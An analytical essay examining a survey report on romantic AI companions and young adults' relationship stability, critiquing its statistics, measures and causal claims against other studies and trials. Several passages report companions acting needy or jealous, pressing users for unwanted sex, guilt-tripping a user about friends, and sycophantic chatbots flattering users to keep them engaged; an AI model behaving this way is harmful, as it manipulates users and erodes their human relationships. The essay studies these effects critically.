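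Pang and colleagues offer more evidence about people with partners, because 10 of their 30 interviewees were married or had a significant other. They recruited mainly through rednote, a Chinese social media platform, and recorded more than 62 hours of interviews, mostly with women. Everyone they interviewed was in a relationship with an AI at the time, so the study leaves out people who had tried one and quit.

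Some interviewees treated the AI as a complement to a human partner. One said that after the AI had relieved her stress, "my relationship with my real partner actually improved". Others compared their partners unfavorably with the AI. A married woman called her AI her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity". Others used the AI as a substitute, more often for friends than for partners, because it was always available and they didn't have to consider its preferences. At least eight of the 30 interviewees said that relying on AI had made them less motivated to spend time with friends and family.

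Pang and colleagues explain these differences with what they call the AI amplifier effect. They argue that a companion follows its user's lead, and so intensifies the user's existing emotional habits. In their view, people who work through problems get better at doing so, while people who avoid conflict avoid it more. This is plausible, but the interviews can't properly test it, because almost any outcome can be traced to some earlier tendency. A test would have to measure people's habits before they started using a companion. The researchers also acknowledge that their own familiarity with virtual romance could have inclined them towards favourable interpretations.

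### Why a public forum understates secrecy

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found little sign of secret use in the 1,506 Reddit posts they analyzed. In 4.1% of posts, the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI, and in 0.7%, or about 11 posts, the writer was hiding it from a partner. Among posts where it was clear whether a partner knew, about 15% involved secret use. In *Secret Soulmates*, 30% of regular users said their partner knew nothing about their use.

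There are good reasons to expect the lower figure from a forum. People hiding a companion from a spouse might avoid posting about it in case the spouse recognises the story. If they posted about the companion without mentioning the spouse, the researchers would have counted them among the 72.1% of posts whose writers were single or mentioned no partner. (The paper's overview calls this whole group single, which the category doesn't justify.) The sample also consisted of the forum's top-ranked posts, and a confession of deceiving a husband may attract fewer votes than a picture of a happy couple.

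Pseudonyms reduce the risk, and Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) point out in *Technically Love* that pseudonyms encourage people to discuss things they wouldn't discuss on sites tied to their real names. But research of this kind still depends on people choosing to post, so it misses anyone who tells nobody about their AI romance. Chang and colleagues started with about 1.4 million Reddit posts and kept the 3,383 in which the writer clearly disclosed a romance with an AI.

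### The case for a supplement

Users who defend having both a human partner and an AI companion usually say the two provide different things. One interviewee told Pang and colleagues that she would discuss mortgage trouble with her partner, not her AI. Another got companionship from her partner and "a sense of love" from the AI. A companion can also offer a fantasy that no partner could fulfil. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants dates only women in real life, but all her AI companions have been male.

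In *AI Widows*, a married blogger with an AI companion argues that the companion can also spare a spouse, because it gives the user somewhere to work through old wounds and unmet longings without "flooding the marriage with every unfiltered feeling". The blogger admits that a spouse may be hurt to see their partner confide elsewhere and may take it as proof that they have failed.

Some partners seem to welcome AI companions. A member of the Reddit forum wrote that her husband wasn't jealous, because he could see her changing in ways that years of therapy hadn't achieved. But acceptance may not last. The forum member torn between a boyfriend and an AI called Cipher reported that the boyfriend "isn't really comfortable with Cipher anymore". Of the 9.1% of posts that addressed the effect on human relationships, about a third described an improvement, a fifth described damage, and the rest were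 neutral or mixed. These proportions probably make the effects look better than they are, since the forum exists to support people who have AI companions.

### The reply that ease is the problem

Willoughby and colleagues see the same convenience as a "short-cut". They argue that people use AI to get what a partner can't or won't provide, and so skip the slow work of learning as a couple to provide it for each other. The user may then feel that the relationship has improved even though nothing between the couple has changed.

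Constant approval could make this worse if, as the authors fear, users come to expect it from people too. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, a research review, notes that a romantic chatbot can affirm users consistently and has none of the competing needs that cause conflict between people. The worry about users' expectations is part of the institutes' "counterfeit" argument, but it doesn't depend on whether talking to a chatbot counts as a relationship.

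The authors add that probably few young adults understand how these products manipulate emotions to keep people using them. Sara Megan Kay, who has written about her Replika "husband" since 2022, disagrees. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), she says that most users know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid". But knowing how a product works may not protect people from it. Chen and Hiniker's participants knew they were talking to software, and several still struggled to stop. In *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026), relationship researcher Denise Marigold describes herself as happily married. She created the boyfriend on Replika with the approval of her husband of 20 years, so neither secrecy nor an unhappy marriage explains her reaction.

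But companions aren't always easy or approving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), based on the experiences of 16 users, describes companions that acted needy or jealous and pressed for sex that users didn't always want. Pang and colleagues interviewed a man who felt guilty whenever he mentioned going out with female friends, because his AI would go quiet and say it hoped he wouldn't forget it. This weakens the claim that companions only flatter, but it doesn't help the case for them as a supplement to human relationships, because a chatbot that acts jealous competes with the people in its user's life.

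Using AI as a supplement can also cause problems, as another of Pang and colleagues' interviewees found. Her therapist had suggested chatting with AI to relieve her feelings, but later advised her not to rely on it too much. By then, she said, she had become more selfish and got upset when friends disagreed with her. Her partner noticed the change too. Willoughby and colleagues asked only users whether a companion enhanced the relationship, so their 68% doesn't include the views of partners like hers.

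## What the report found about relationship quality

Most users believed that an AI companion enhanced their human relationship, but their other answers only partly support that belief. Willoughby and colleagues found that the most engaged AI users reported higher relationship satisfaction than other respondents, but poorer communication with their partner and a less stable relationship.

### The two groups

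The user group was the 9% of the sample, or about 219 people, who often both chatted and role-played. The results therefore don't describe all of the 15% whom the authors call regular users, or everyone who has tried an AI companion.

The authors describe the comparison group as people who "occasionally, infrequently, or never" interacted with AI companions. Their chart labels this group "No AI Use", which can't be right, because about a third of the sample had at least experimented with chatting. The description also doesn't cover the roughly 240 people who often did one of the two activities but not both. They outnumber the whole user group, and the authors don't make clear whether the comparison group included them.

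This probably didn't distort the results much. Suppose the comparison group includes all 240, and their relationships are exactly as stable as those of the most engaged users. Taking them out would widen the gap in stability between the two groups from 14 percentage points to about 16. (This calculation isn't in the report.)

Reducing a four-point scale of AI use to two groups lost more useful information. If stability fell at each step from people who never used a companion to people who often did, that would strengthen the case that the amount of use matters. A drop only among people who answered "often" might instead reflect what kind of person chooses that answer. The survey collected the data needed to check this, but the report gives only the two-group comparison.

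### What splitting the scores loses

"Secret Soulmates" also splits the outcomes in two, classing each person's satisfaction, communication and stability as either "high" or "average or low", without publishing the cut-off points. Someone just below the stability cut-off is therefore grouped with someone on the verge of leaving, while someone who scored a fraction of a point higher is classed as "high".

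The cut-offs also set very different standards. In the comparison group, which excluded heavy AI users, 82% of people had high-quality communication, but only 42% had a highly stable relationship. Since most of this group missed the stability cut-off, missing it doesn't mean that a relationship is about to collapse.

With a two-way outcome like this, the usual method is logistic regression, and the authors' results suggest that they used it. The model has this form:

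ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *user* + terms for the controls

Here *p* is a person's chance of a high score, so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds. The term *user* is 1 for the most engaged users and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient *b* is estimated from the data, and e raised to the power *b* is these users' odds divided by the odds of other people with the same values on the control variables. For example, if the result is 0.54, these users' odds are 46% lower.

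The authors controlled for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance. This helps rule out some simple explanations, such as that AI users were less religious and less religious people had less stable relationships. But the authors didn't control for how long couples had been together or whether they were married. Married respondents used AI companions most. If they had also been together longer, their relationships had had more time to run into trouble, which could create a link between AI use and low stability. Marriage might also make relationships more stable, in which case leaving it out would hide part of the link.

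### Odds reported as likelihoods

The table shows each group's chance of a high score after the authors adjusted for the controls. The percentage-point and relative changes are calculated from the published chances.

| High score for | Other respondents | Most engaged users | Difference | Relative change in chance | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 42.4% | 28.2% | −14.2 points | −33% | −46% |
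| Communication | 82.4% | 73.9% | −8.5 points | −10% | −40% |
| Satisfaction | 49.3% | 56.9% | +7.6 points | +15% | +36% |

The odds of a stable relationship are 0.424 ÷ 0.576, or 0.736, among other respondents and 0.282 ÷ 0.718, or 0.393, among the most engaged users, which is about 46% lower. The odds of good communication are 4.68 among other respondents and 2.83 among the most engaged users, and the odds of high satisfaction are 0.97 and 1.32. These differences match the published changes in odds to within rounding.

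"Secret Soulmates" does not consistently distinguish odds from likelihood. It correctly describes the 36% for satisfaction as a change in odds, but it says that AI use lowered the *likelihood* of a stable relationship by 46% and was associated with a 40% decrease in the likelihood of high-quality communication. A little later, it gives the same two decreases in likelihood as 14% and 9%, meaning percentage points. The researchers' article for the Institute for Family Studies gives only the 46% and the 40%, again as likelihoods.

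Journalists repeated the larger numbers. KSL, a Utah news outlet, reported that Willoughby and colleagues had linked romantic chatbot use to a "46% decrease in the likelihood of being in a stable relationship". The news site AfroTech said users were "46% less likely to describe their relationships as stable". If that were true, about 23% of the most engaged users would have had highly stable relationships, but the chart shows 28%.

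The mistake matters most for communication. Someone who reads that high-quality communication was 40% less likely among users would expect the rate to fall from 82% to about 49%. In fact, 74% of the heaviest users communicated well with their partners, by the report's own standard.

The communication result looks more serious when the comparison uses the share of people without high-quality communication. That share was 26.1% among the most engaged users, about one and a half times the 17.6% among other respondents. The difference in percentage points is the same either way, and it is modest for communication (8.5 points) and fairly large for stability.

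### How firm the three results are

"Secret Soulmates" calls the increase in satisfaction "slight" and elsewhere describes it as weak, but in percentage points it is almost as big as the decrease in communication, which the report presents as one of its main warnings. Among 219 users, the differences amount to about 17 more people with high scores for satisfaction, about 19 fewer for communication, and about 31 fewer for stability.

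The gaps are uncertain because the survey had so few users. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives 95% margins of six or seven points either way, even if the respondents are treated as a random sample. The true gap could then be about 8 to 20 points for stability, 2 to 15 for communication and 1 to 15 for satisfaction. Stability is the firmest of the three results, and the satisfaction gap is only just distinguishable from chance.

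Hakala reached a similar result in the master's thesis using structural equation modelling, a method that estimates several linked relationships between variables at once. AI companion use was still associated with lower stability, but it had no significant direct link with satisfaction. A link with satisfaction appeared only among people who found their companion highly realistic.

The thesis doesn't independently confirm the stability result, because it uses the same data. But it shows that the satisfaction result depends on how researchers analyse the data. Hakala submitted the thesis in April 2026, a month before the report presented higher satisfaction among users as half of a paradox.

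### What "stability" measures

The survey measured stability with three questions from RELATE, a questionnaire about couples (Busby, Holman and Taniguchi, 2001). *Differentiation of self and relationship attachment, quality, and stability* (Rodríguez-González, Bell and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording of these questions. People report how often they have thought their relationship "might be in trouble", how often they and their partner have "discussed ending" it, and how often they have "broken up or separated and then gotten back together". Answers run from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and researchers reverse them so that a high score means a stable relationship.

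None of these questions records a final breakup. The third counts only separations that ended in a reunion, and everyone in the *Secret Soulmates* sample still had a partner. Willoughby and colleagues didn't follow any couples over time, so they observed no breakups or divorces. They still write in their summary that AI companion use is linked to "an increased likelihood that couples will break up or divorce", a claim that Deseret News and KSL both repeated.

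Couples who often talk about ending their relationship probably split up more often than couples who never do, so the authors' claim is a plausible forecast, though they present it as a finding. Their survey could understate the risk, because it left out anyone whose relationship had already ended over an AI companion.

The questions also don't specify a time period, at least as Rodríguez-González and colleagues print them. A couple who nearly separated three years ago could score low even if they have been happy ever since and neither had used a chatbot at the time.

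One partner's answers may still be a decent guide to how both partners see the relationship. Rodríguez-González and colleagues asked both partners in 342 American couples the stability questions, and the partners' scores had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement. These couples were nearly all married and in their forties on average, so younger couples who are only dating may agree less.

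The same couples' scores also give some reason for splitting the sample. Before reversal, the scores averaged about 1.6 out of 5, close to "never". When most people score near one end of a scale, an average can be hard to interpret, and separating people who report almost no trouble from everyone else is a sensible alternative. But "highly stable" then means close to "never in trouble", a demanding standard for people in their twenties who may still be deciding whether to stay together.

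### A puzzling source for the communication scale

The authors measured communication with a four-item scale that they call validated. The source they cite for it is an "online self-disclosure scale", which is not about couples. Mýlek, Dedkova and Schouten created that scale for a survey of 1,530 Czech teenagers aged 13 to 18, reported in *Adolescents’ Online Communication and Self-Disclosure to Online and Offline Acquaintances*. The four items asked how often the teenagers discussed personal topics over the internet, such as how they really felt, with answers from "never" to "several times a day".

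Willoughby and colleagues may have adapted these questions to ask how often people confide in their partners, as the number of items matches. If so, the scale measured how much people disclose rather than how well they communicate. A couple who share their feelings every day in furious arguments could score higher than a quiet couple who understand each other well. "Lower-quality communication" would then mean only that heavy users confide less in their partners.

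Or the authors may have attached the reference to the wrong scale. Mýlek and colleagues also used three items about whether people find it easier to communicate online than in person. One of them, "On the Internet, it is easier for me to talk about my feelings", closely resembles the *Secret Soulmates* question about whether it is easier to talk about feelings with AI. The reference may belong with that question, and the communication scale may come from somewhere else. Until the authors publish the four questions, nobody outside the team can be sure what the 40% decrease in odds refers to.

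### Why satisfaction and stability usually go together

The most engaged AI users scored higher on relationship satisfaction but lower on stability. This is surprising because people who are happy in a relationship usually think less about ending it. In the American couples that Rodríguez-González and colleagues studied, the correlation between relationship quality and stability was 0.63 for women and 0.70 for men.

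This is possible because the two scales measure different things. Someone can stay in an unhappy relationship for years. Rodríguez-González and colleagues add that a person can be fairly satisfied but remain open to finding a "better" partner. Willoughby and colleagues believe something similar is happening to AI users.

Most of the puzzle disappears when we look at what the users were satisfied with. The satisfaction scale has five questions about different parts of the relationship, including physical intimacy and the quality of communication. When the authors analysed each question separately, they found that AI use went with higher satisfaction only for physical intimacy. (In their conclusion they soften this to "particularly" physical intimacy.)

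A different answer to just one of the five questions can still change the overall result. Answering 4 instead of 3 on physical intimacy, with the other answers unchanged, raises a person's average by 0.2 points. That can move someone just below the cut-off into the "highly satisfied" group. So the evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline result: the most engaged users were happier with their physical relationship, but no happier with the rest of it.

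### More sex, and more of everything else sexual

The most engaged users also reported more of every kind of sexual activity the authors describe. The averages below are scores on answer scales the authors don't explain, so readers can't convert them into times per week or month.

| Sexual behaviour | Most engaged users | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masturbation | 3.36 | 2.46 | 0.90 |
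| Pornography use | 2.94 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Intercourse with partner | 1.97 | 1.76 | 0.21 |

Some of the difference in the first two rows may reflect AI use itself. About 8% of the whole sample often masturbated while talking to a companion, and people who generate explicit pictures with AI may well count them as pornography. "Secret Soulmates" also doesn't mention controlling for sex in these comparisons. Men were somewhat more likely than women to use AI companions, and if they also watched more pornography, that would widen the gap.

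The result for intercourse is more informative, because people can't have intercourse with a chatbot. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = .009), and it doesn't fit the idea that users have given up sex with their partners in favor of a chatbot.

It also suggests an explanation for the higher satisfaction. People with a strong interest in sex may have more of it with their partners, watch more pornography and be more drawn to sexual role-play with AI. They would then be happier than average with their physical relationship because they have more sex, but they could still argue with their partners and talk about splitting up. The report doesn't discuss this possibility, and the published figures can't confirm it.

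### The authors' explanation: "fragile satisfaction"

Willoughby and colleagues see the higher satisfaction as a possible warning sign. They suggest that some users turn to an AI companion after a conflict, feel better, and so never have the difficult conversation with their partner. The problem stops bothering them, so the relationship seems fine even though they haven't solved it. The researchers call this "fragile satisfaction". Eventually the user may start to long for a new partner who understands them as well as the AI seems to, and those thoughts would lower the stability score.

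In their article for the Institute for Family Studies, the authors write more confidently that the pattern is "likely due to the false and temporary sense of happiness" that companions bring.

The explanation has some appeal because it accounts for high satisfaction, low stability and poor communication together, and because satisfaction questions capture how people feel when they answer. In interviews with other researchers, some young people described something similar, including the woman whose AI companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

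The idea that chatbots soothe users after arguments doesn't fit the detailed results very well. If that were the reason, users should have been more satisfied with communication or with the relationship in general, but they were more satisfied only with physical intimacy. *Secret Soulmates* also suggests that companions provide quick sexual satisfaction. That comes closer, but the question was about physical intimacy *with the partner*, and a user who got sexual satisfaction from a chatbot instead might just as easily feel worse about the partner.

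Calling the satisfaction "fragile" also predicts that it will fade, which a survey that measured people once can't show. The report qualifies the idea with "perhaps" and "it is possible," and the idea deserves no more confidence than those words express.

### Another possibility: people who pick high answers

The same paradox could arise from how respondents use answer scales, even if their satisfaction isn't fragile. This is an inference from the wording of the questions, and the report doesn't discuss it.

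Some people tend to choose answers near the top of any scale. They say they are "very satisfied" with their relationship, which gives them a high satisfaction score. They also say it has been in trouble "very often", which gives them a low stability score once the researchers reverse the answers. And they say they "often" chat and "often" role-play with an AI companion, which puts them in the user group. Some insincere respondents answer this way, but so do some honest people who like strong answers.

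Suppose 33 of the 219 most engaged users answered in this way, which is 15% of the group but only 1.4% of the whole sample. All 33 would count as highly satisfied and none as highly stable. If the other 186 users were just like the comparison group, 57% of the 219 would be highly satisfied, the same as the published figure, and 36% would be highly stable, against 42% of the comparison group. These 33 people could therefore account for the whole difference in satisfaction and a little under half of the difference in stability.

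A habit of picking high answers could also explain the higher scores for masturbation, pornography and intercourse, if a higher number meant more frequent activity. It would also push up the reliability figures for the relationship scales. The reported figures, .83 to .88, show that people who gave a high answer to one question on a scale tended to give high answers to the others.

But a habit of giving high answers probably explains at most part of the pattern. Even in the example above, more than half of the stability gap remains. People with this habit should be more satisfied with everything, but the users were more satisfied only with physical intimacy. The users also reported worse communication. That counts against the explanation if the questions asked how often they confide in their partner, since high answers would have raised the score. If the questions asked about criticism or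 shouting, high answers would have lowered the score, and the result would fit the explanation.

The authors could test this with their existing data by checking whether the most engaged users also gave unusually high answers to questions unrelated to AI, sex or relationships. They could then remove the people who did and see how much of the stability gap remains.

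## Whether AI companions cause the trouble in relationships

Willoughby and colleagues concede that "the direction of these relationships is unclear", because they surveyed each person only once. Yet the heading over that passage is "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships", and they later write that regular use "lowered" the likelihood of a stable relationship. Others also present AI use as the cause. The title of Hakala's thesis describes it as "eroding" stability, although the data can show only an association. The OECD's AI-generated entry classes the survey's subject as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", meaning that AI has already done harm.

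### Four explanations for the same numbers

Using an AI companion may weaken a relationship, or the relationship may weaken first and lead one partner to seek comfort from an AI. The two could also reinforce each other, for example if a lonely husband confides in a chatbot, talks less to his wife and becomes lonelier. A separate factor, such as depression, loneliness or a strong interest in sex, may also lead people both to AI companions and to trouble with their partners.

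All four would produce the link that the survey found. They differ in what should happen over time.

| Explanation | Order of events | If the user stops |
|---|---|---|
| AI use weakens the relationship | Stability falls after use begins or increases | The relationship at least partly recovers |
| A weak relationship leads to AI use | Stability is already low when use begins | Little changes, or the user feels worse |
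| Each feeds the other | Falling stability leads to more use, and more use to lower stability | The relationship improves, but the original problem remains |
| A third factor drives both | Both follow changes in, for example, depression | Little changes unless the third factor does |

Some evidence points to depression as a third factor. Dolan reports that the same team's 2025 survey linked romantic AI use to poorer mental health. Smith and colleagues describe a study of the chatbot SimSimi in which the most active users were more likely than casual users to discuss sadness and suicidal thoughts, and were more depressed than users in general. The relationship models in *Secret Soulmates* don't control for depression, loneliness or interest in sex.

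Depression could explain part of the gap in relationship stability. Suppose, for illustration, that depressed people have a 20% chance of a highly stable relationship and everyone else has a 50% chance. Depression alone would then produce the survey's figures, 42% for the comparison group and 28% for the most engaged users, only if about a quarter of the comparison group and nearly three-quarters of the users were depressed. A difference that large seems unlikely. But if a quarter of the comparison group and half of the users were depressed, depression would account for about half of the gap.

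### What randomised trials have found

Researchers can rule out most of these alternatives by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot, because the groups should then be alike in everything else. Nobody seems to have done this with romantic companions and couples. The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* notes that research on romantic chatbots still relies on observation. The available trials tested other kinds of chatbots, mostly for their effects on loneliness and social life.

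*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The personal topics were meant to resemble conversations with an AI companion. People assigned to them ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a regression coefficient of 0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).

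People in the trial who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier (0.03) and more dependent on it (0.10), and socialised less (−0.05), after adjusting for where each person had started. But participants chose how long to chat, so these results are correlations. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what happens to people who don't. Although 56% of participants were married or in a relationship, none of the four main outcomes was about a partner.

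In a later trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) took AI away instead. They blocked access to more than thirty AI assistants for 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half lost access for two weeks, and the control group lost it for one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the control group's, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations). Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness remained.

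This study is good evidence that AI use can replace human contact. Some participants wrote that without AI they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help. But romantic use probably played little part, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and may have expected to feel better as a result.

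The result suggests another problem with the *Secret Soulmates* comparison. People who often chat and role-play with an AI companion probably use chatbots a lot for other things too. If heavy chatbot use of any kind keeps couples from talking to each other, part of the gap in communication may come from everyday uses, such as asking ChatGPT about dinner, the car or the children's homework, rather than from AI companions. The survey's published analyses don't separate the two.

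In a trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), texting daily with a randomly assigned person eased loneliness more than texting daily with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The result is still relevant to someone who texts a companion instead of a person, but texting a stranger is a poor proxy for texting a spouse.

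### What studies lasting a year have found

Trials of a few weeks may be too short to reveal damage to a marriage. Longer studies have followed people without assigning them to groups, which at least shows whether the AI companion use or the relationship trouble came first.

The most relevant study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. It tested whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later use. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not predict a later loss of connection. Together, these results are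 consistent with loneliness and chatbot use each increasing the other, though the researchers warn that their analyses were exploratory.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who initially used it intensively tended later to use it more for companionship and to confide in it more. Those still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person (a link of about −0.15 standard deviations) and had lower well-being.

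But heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. The apparent harm was indirect, through chatbot use and social contact at the second survey. The researchers measured both at the same time, so seeing few friends may have led people to chat more, rather than the reverse. Nearly two-thirds of the participants also dropped out. Among those who stayed and kept using chatbots, fewer than 4% described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner, so the study provides little evidence about romantic use.

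*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* used Reddit posts to compare changes in people who took up companion chatbots with changes in similar people who did not. The chatbot users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. Matching similar people makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for a breakup or an illness that someone didn't mention on Reddit.

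### Whether companions raise expectations

The case in "Secret Soulmates" rests on several ways an AI companion might harm a relationship. The first, part of its "counterfeit" argument, is that users may come to expect a partner to be as agreeable as a chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, come closest to testing whether AI companions cause the trouble in relationships. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The agreeable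 chatbot's users spent just as much time with other people, but felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

So flattery can make human company seem a little worse by comparison. This supports the argument in "Secret Soulmates", but the question covered all social interactions, not just those with a partner. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot made participants expect that being understood by someone close to them would take more effort (0.18 standard deviations). The effect was stronger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

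*Secret Soulmates* itself contains evidence against this mechanism. If companions made partners seem disappointing, the most engaged users should have been less satisfied with their relationships, but they reported being more satisfied.

Higher expectations can also do some good. Some of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said their AI romance had given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. Thinking about leaving a bad relationship would lower someone's stability score but might be sensible.

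### Whether confiding in a chatbot replaces talking to a partner

The authors also worry about triangulation, in which users complain to the chatbot about a partner instead of talking to the partner. They fear this could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and draw them away from the partner.

A chatbot can plausibly take over some of what a partner does, mainly by listening. Smith and colleagues conclude from their review that chatbots can make people feel understood, give emotional support and advice, and offer a safe place to explore new interests or identities. Chatbots can't hug anyone or pick up a relative from the airport. They also can't give users the satisfaction of being chosen by someone who could have said no, and they offer little chance to support someone else.

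In the one-conversation experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were more likely to feel they had already discussed their problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). In the three-week trial, people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the agreeable chatbot narrowed that preference more than the neutral chatbot did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured what people felt and intended, but didn't check whether anyone actually told a partner less.

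One experiment with couples suggests that a chatbot's effect on a relationship depends largely on what it encourages. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 36 couples to talk with the help of one of three chatbots. The first only asked the couple questions. The second also reassured them and gave them choices about what to discuss, and they confided more deeply. The third also prompted each partner to respond supportively to the other, and it was the only one that reliably made couples feel closer. The study was small and didn't involve an AI companion, but it shows that a chatbot can direct people towards their partners. Makers of AI companions have less reason to design for this, because their product is meant to be the partner.

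### Whether companions help people avoid conflict

The authors' idea of "fragile satisfaction" depends on users turning to a companion instead of settling a disagreement with their partner.

The feeling of having talked enough fits this account. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot gave more self-focused advice, which was less considerate of others, than the other chatbots did. They cite an earlier experiment in which flattery made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But when they tested 1,099 more people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or see less of that person's point of view.

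None of this evidence comes from observing couples' arguments. A chatbot could also calm someone down enough to have a better conversation with their partner the next morning, and some users say theirs has. To find out which effect is more common, researchers would need to know what couples did after the user closed the app.

### Whether the products are built to keep people away from their partners

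Finally, Smith and colleagues suggest a commercial mechanism, in which developers design companions to keep people using them for longer, and the extra hours may take time away from the partner. They describe apps that unlock new features for frequent users, and chatbots that seem needy if the user doesn't return every day.

Companies could cause the same problem without such tricks, simply by giving customers what they like. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the one that agreed with them, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

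But many people lose interest. Smith and colleagues describe a two-week study in which new Replika users spent about 20 minutes on the app on the first day and about 10 minutes a day from the third day on. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were asked to spend five minutes a day and averaged 5.3. About a quarter of the people whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year had stopped using Character.AI. If companions do draw people away from their partners, they probably do so for a minority of heavy users, who are also the people most likely to have had problems already.

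The size of the effects also suggests that some of the stability gap in *Secret Soulmates* reflects who uses AI companions in the first place. If stability scores followed a bell curve, the gap would be a little under 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week trial and four times the change in loneliness when people gave up AI. This conversion is rough, and the studies measured different things. Months of romance may have a larger effect than a few weeks with an assistant, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

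### The comparison with pornography

Since direct evidence is scarce, Willoughby and colleagues draw on research about pornography. They write that two decades of studies have found that regular use can lead to unrealistic expectations about sex, frustration with a partner, dissatisfaction with intimacy and thoughts of leaving. They expect AI companions to have similar effects.

Comparing AI companions to pornography is reasonable because both are private, available at any hour and tailored to the user's tastes, and some people use AI companions to produce pornography. But people may turn to either one because they are already unhappy in their relationship, so the older research on pornography doesn't settle whether AI companions cause the unhappiness or result from it.

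The comparison with pornography fails on sex, where it should be strongest. If companions affected relationships the way the authors say pornography does, heavy users should be less satisfied with physical intimacy. Instead they were more satisfied with it and had more intercourse with their partners. Unlike pornography, companions also chat with users about their day and can bring up an earlier quarrel with a spouse. The authors say companions could cause emotional problems that most pornography doesn't, but research on pornography can't show how serious those problems would be.

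The comparison also creates a problem for the authors' causal claim. The most engaged AI users watched considerably more pornography than other respondents. If pornography makes relationships less stable, as the authors believe, it could explain part of the link between AI companions and instability. The authors measured pornography use but don't list it among the controls in their relationship models. Adding it would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret if AI companions also lead people to watch more pornography.

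### A study that could tell the explanations apart

A better study would recruit couples, survey both partners separately every month or two for at least a year, and record AI use from the apps instead of relying on participants' memory. If 10% of partnered young adults use AI companions regularly, 1,000 couples would include about 200 regular users.

The researchers could then compare each person with themselves. If AI use weakens relationships, the *partner's* stability score should fall after months in which the user chatted more than usual. If weak relationships lead to AI use, the score should fall before the chatting increases. This comparison removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong strong interest in sex. Depression and loneliness change from month to month, so the surveys would have to measure them each time. Using the partner's answers would also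 remove the problem of people who choose high answers to everything.

The researchers could also ask a random half of the users to stop for a month. Zhao and colleagues have shown that people will agree to stop for two weeks if paid. Researchers can also assign people to start using a companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned some participants to chat with Replika for three weeks. But Smith and colleagues warn that participants could become attached to a chatbot and grieve when the study ends. They add that people assigned a chatbot often lose interest, so the results may not apply to those who seek one out.

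Stopping could also be painful, and a grieving user may be a difficult partner for a while. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, negative posts on its Reddit forum stayed above their earlier level for nearly a month. If a trial ended after two weeks, researchers might mistake the strain from quitting for evidence that the companion had been helping the relationship.

Secrecy is the hardest problem, because few people who hide their AI use from a partner would volunteer for a study that logs their chats and surveys that partner. Researchers could promise to keep each partner's data private and describe the study as one about technology in general, but they would probably still miss many of the couples the authors worry about most.

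### Which advice depends on the causal claim

Willoughby and colleagues want couples to talk openly about AI companions, young adults to learn about the risks, and policymakers to take the subject seriously. They argue that the link matters whether companions cause trouble or troubled people seek them out.

This is largely right for couples. If someone would be upset to discover their partner's AI girlfriend, they have reason to raise the subject, whether or not AI companions make relationships less stable. Heavy use may also be a sign that something else needs attention. The case for teaching people how companies profit from their attention doesn't depend on the survey's results.

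Other advice does depend on whether companions cause the trouble. Telling people to give up a companion to save their relationship makes sense only if the companion is harming it. If the relationship was already failing, giving up the companion would leave the underlying problem in place and could take away a source of comfort. A law restricting companions for adults to protect marriages would need even stronger evidence, including some idea of how many relationships it would help.

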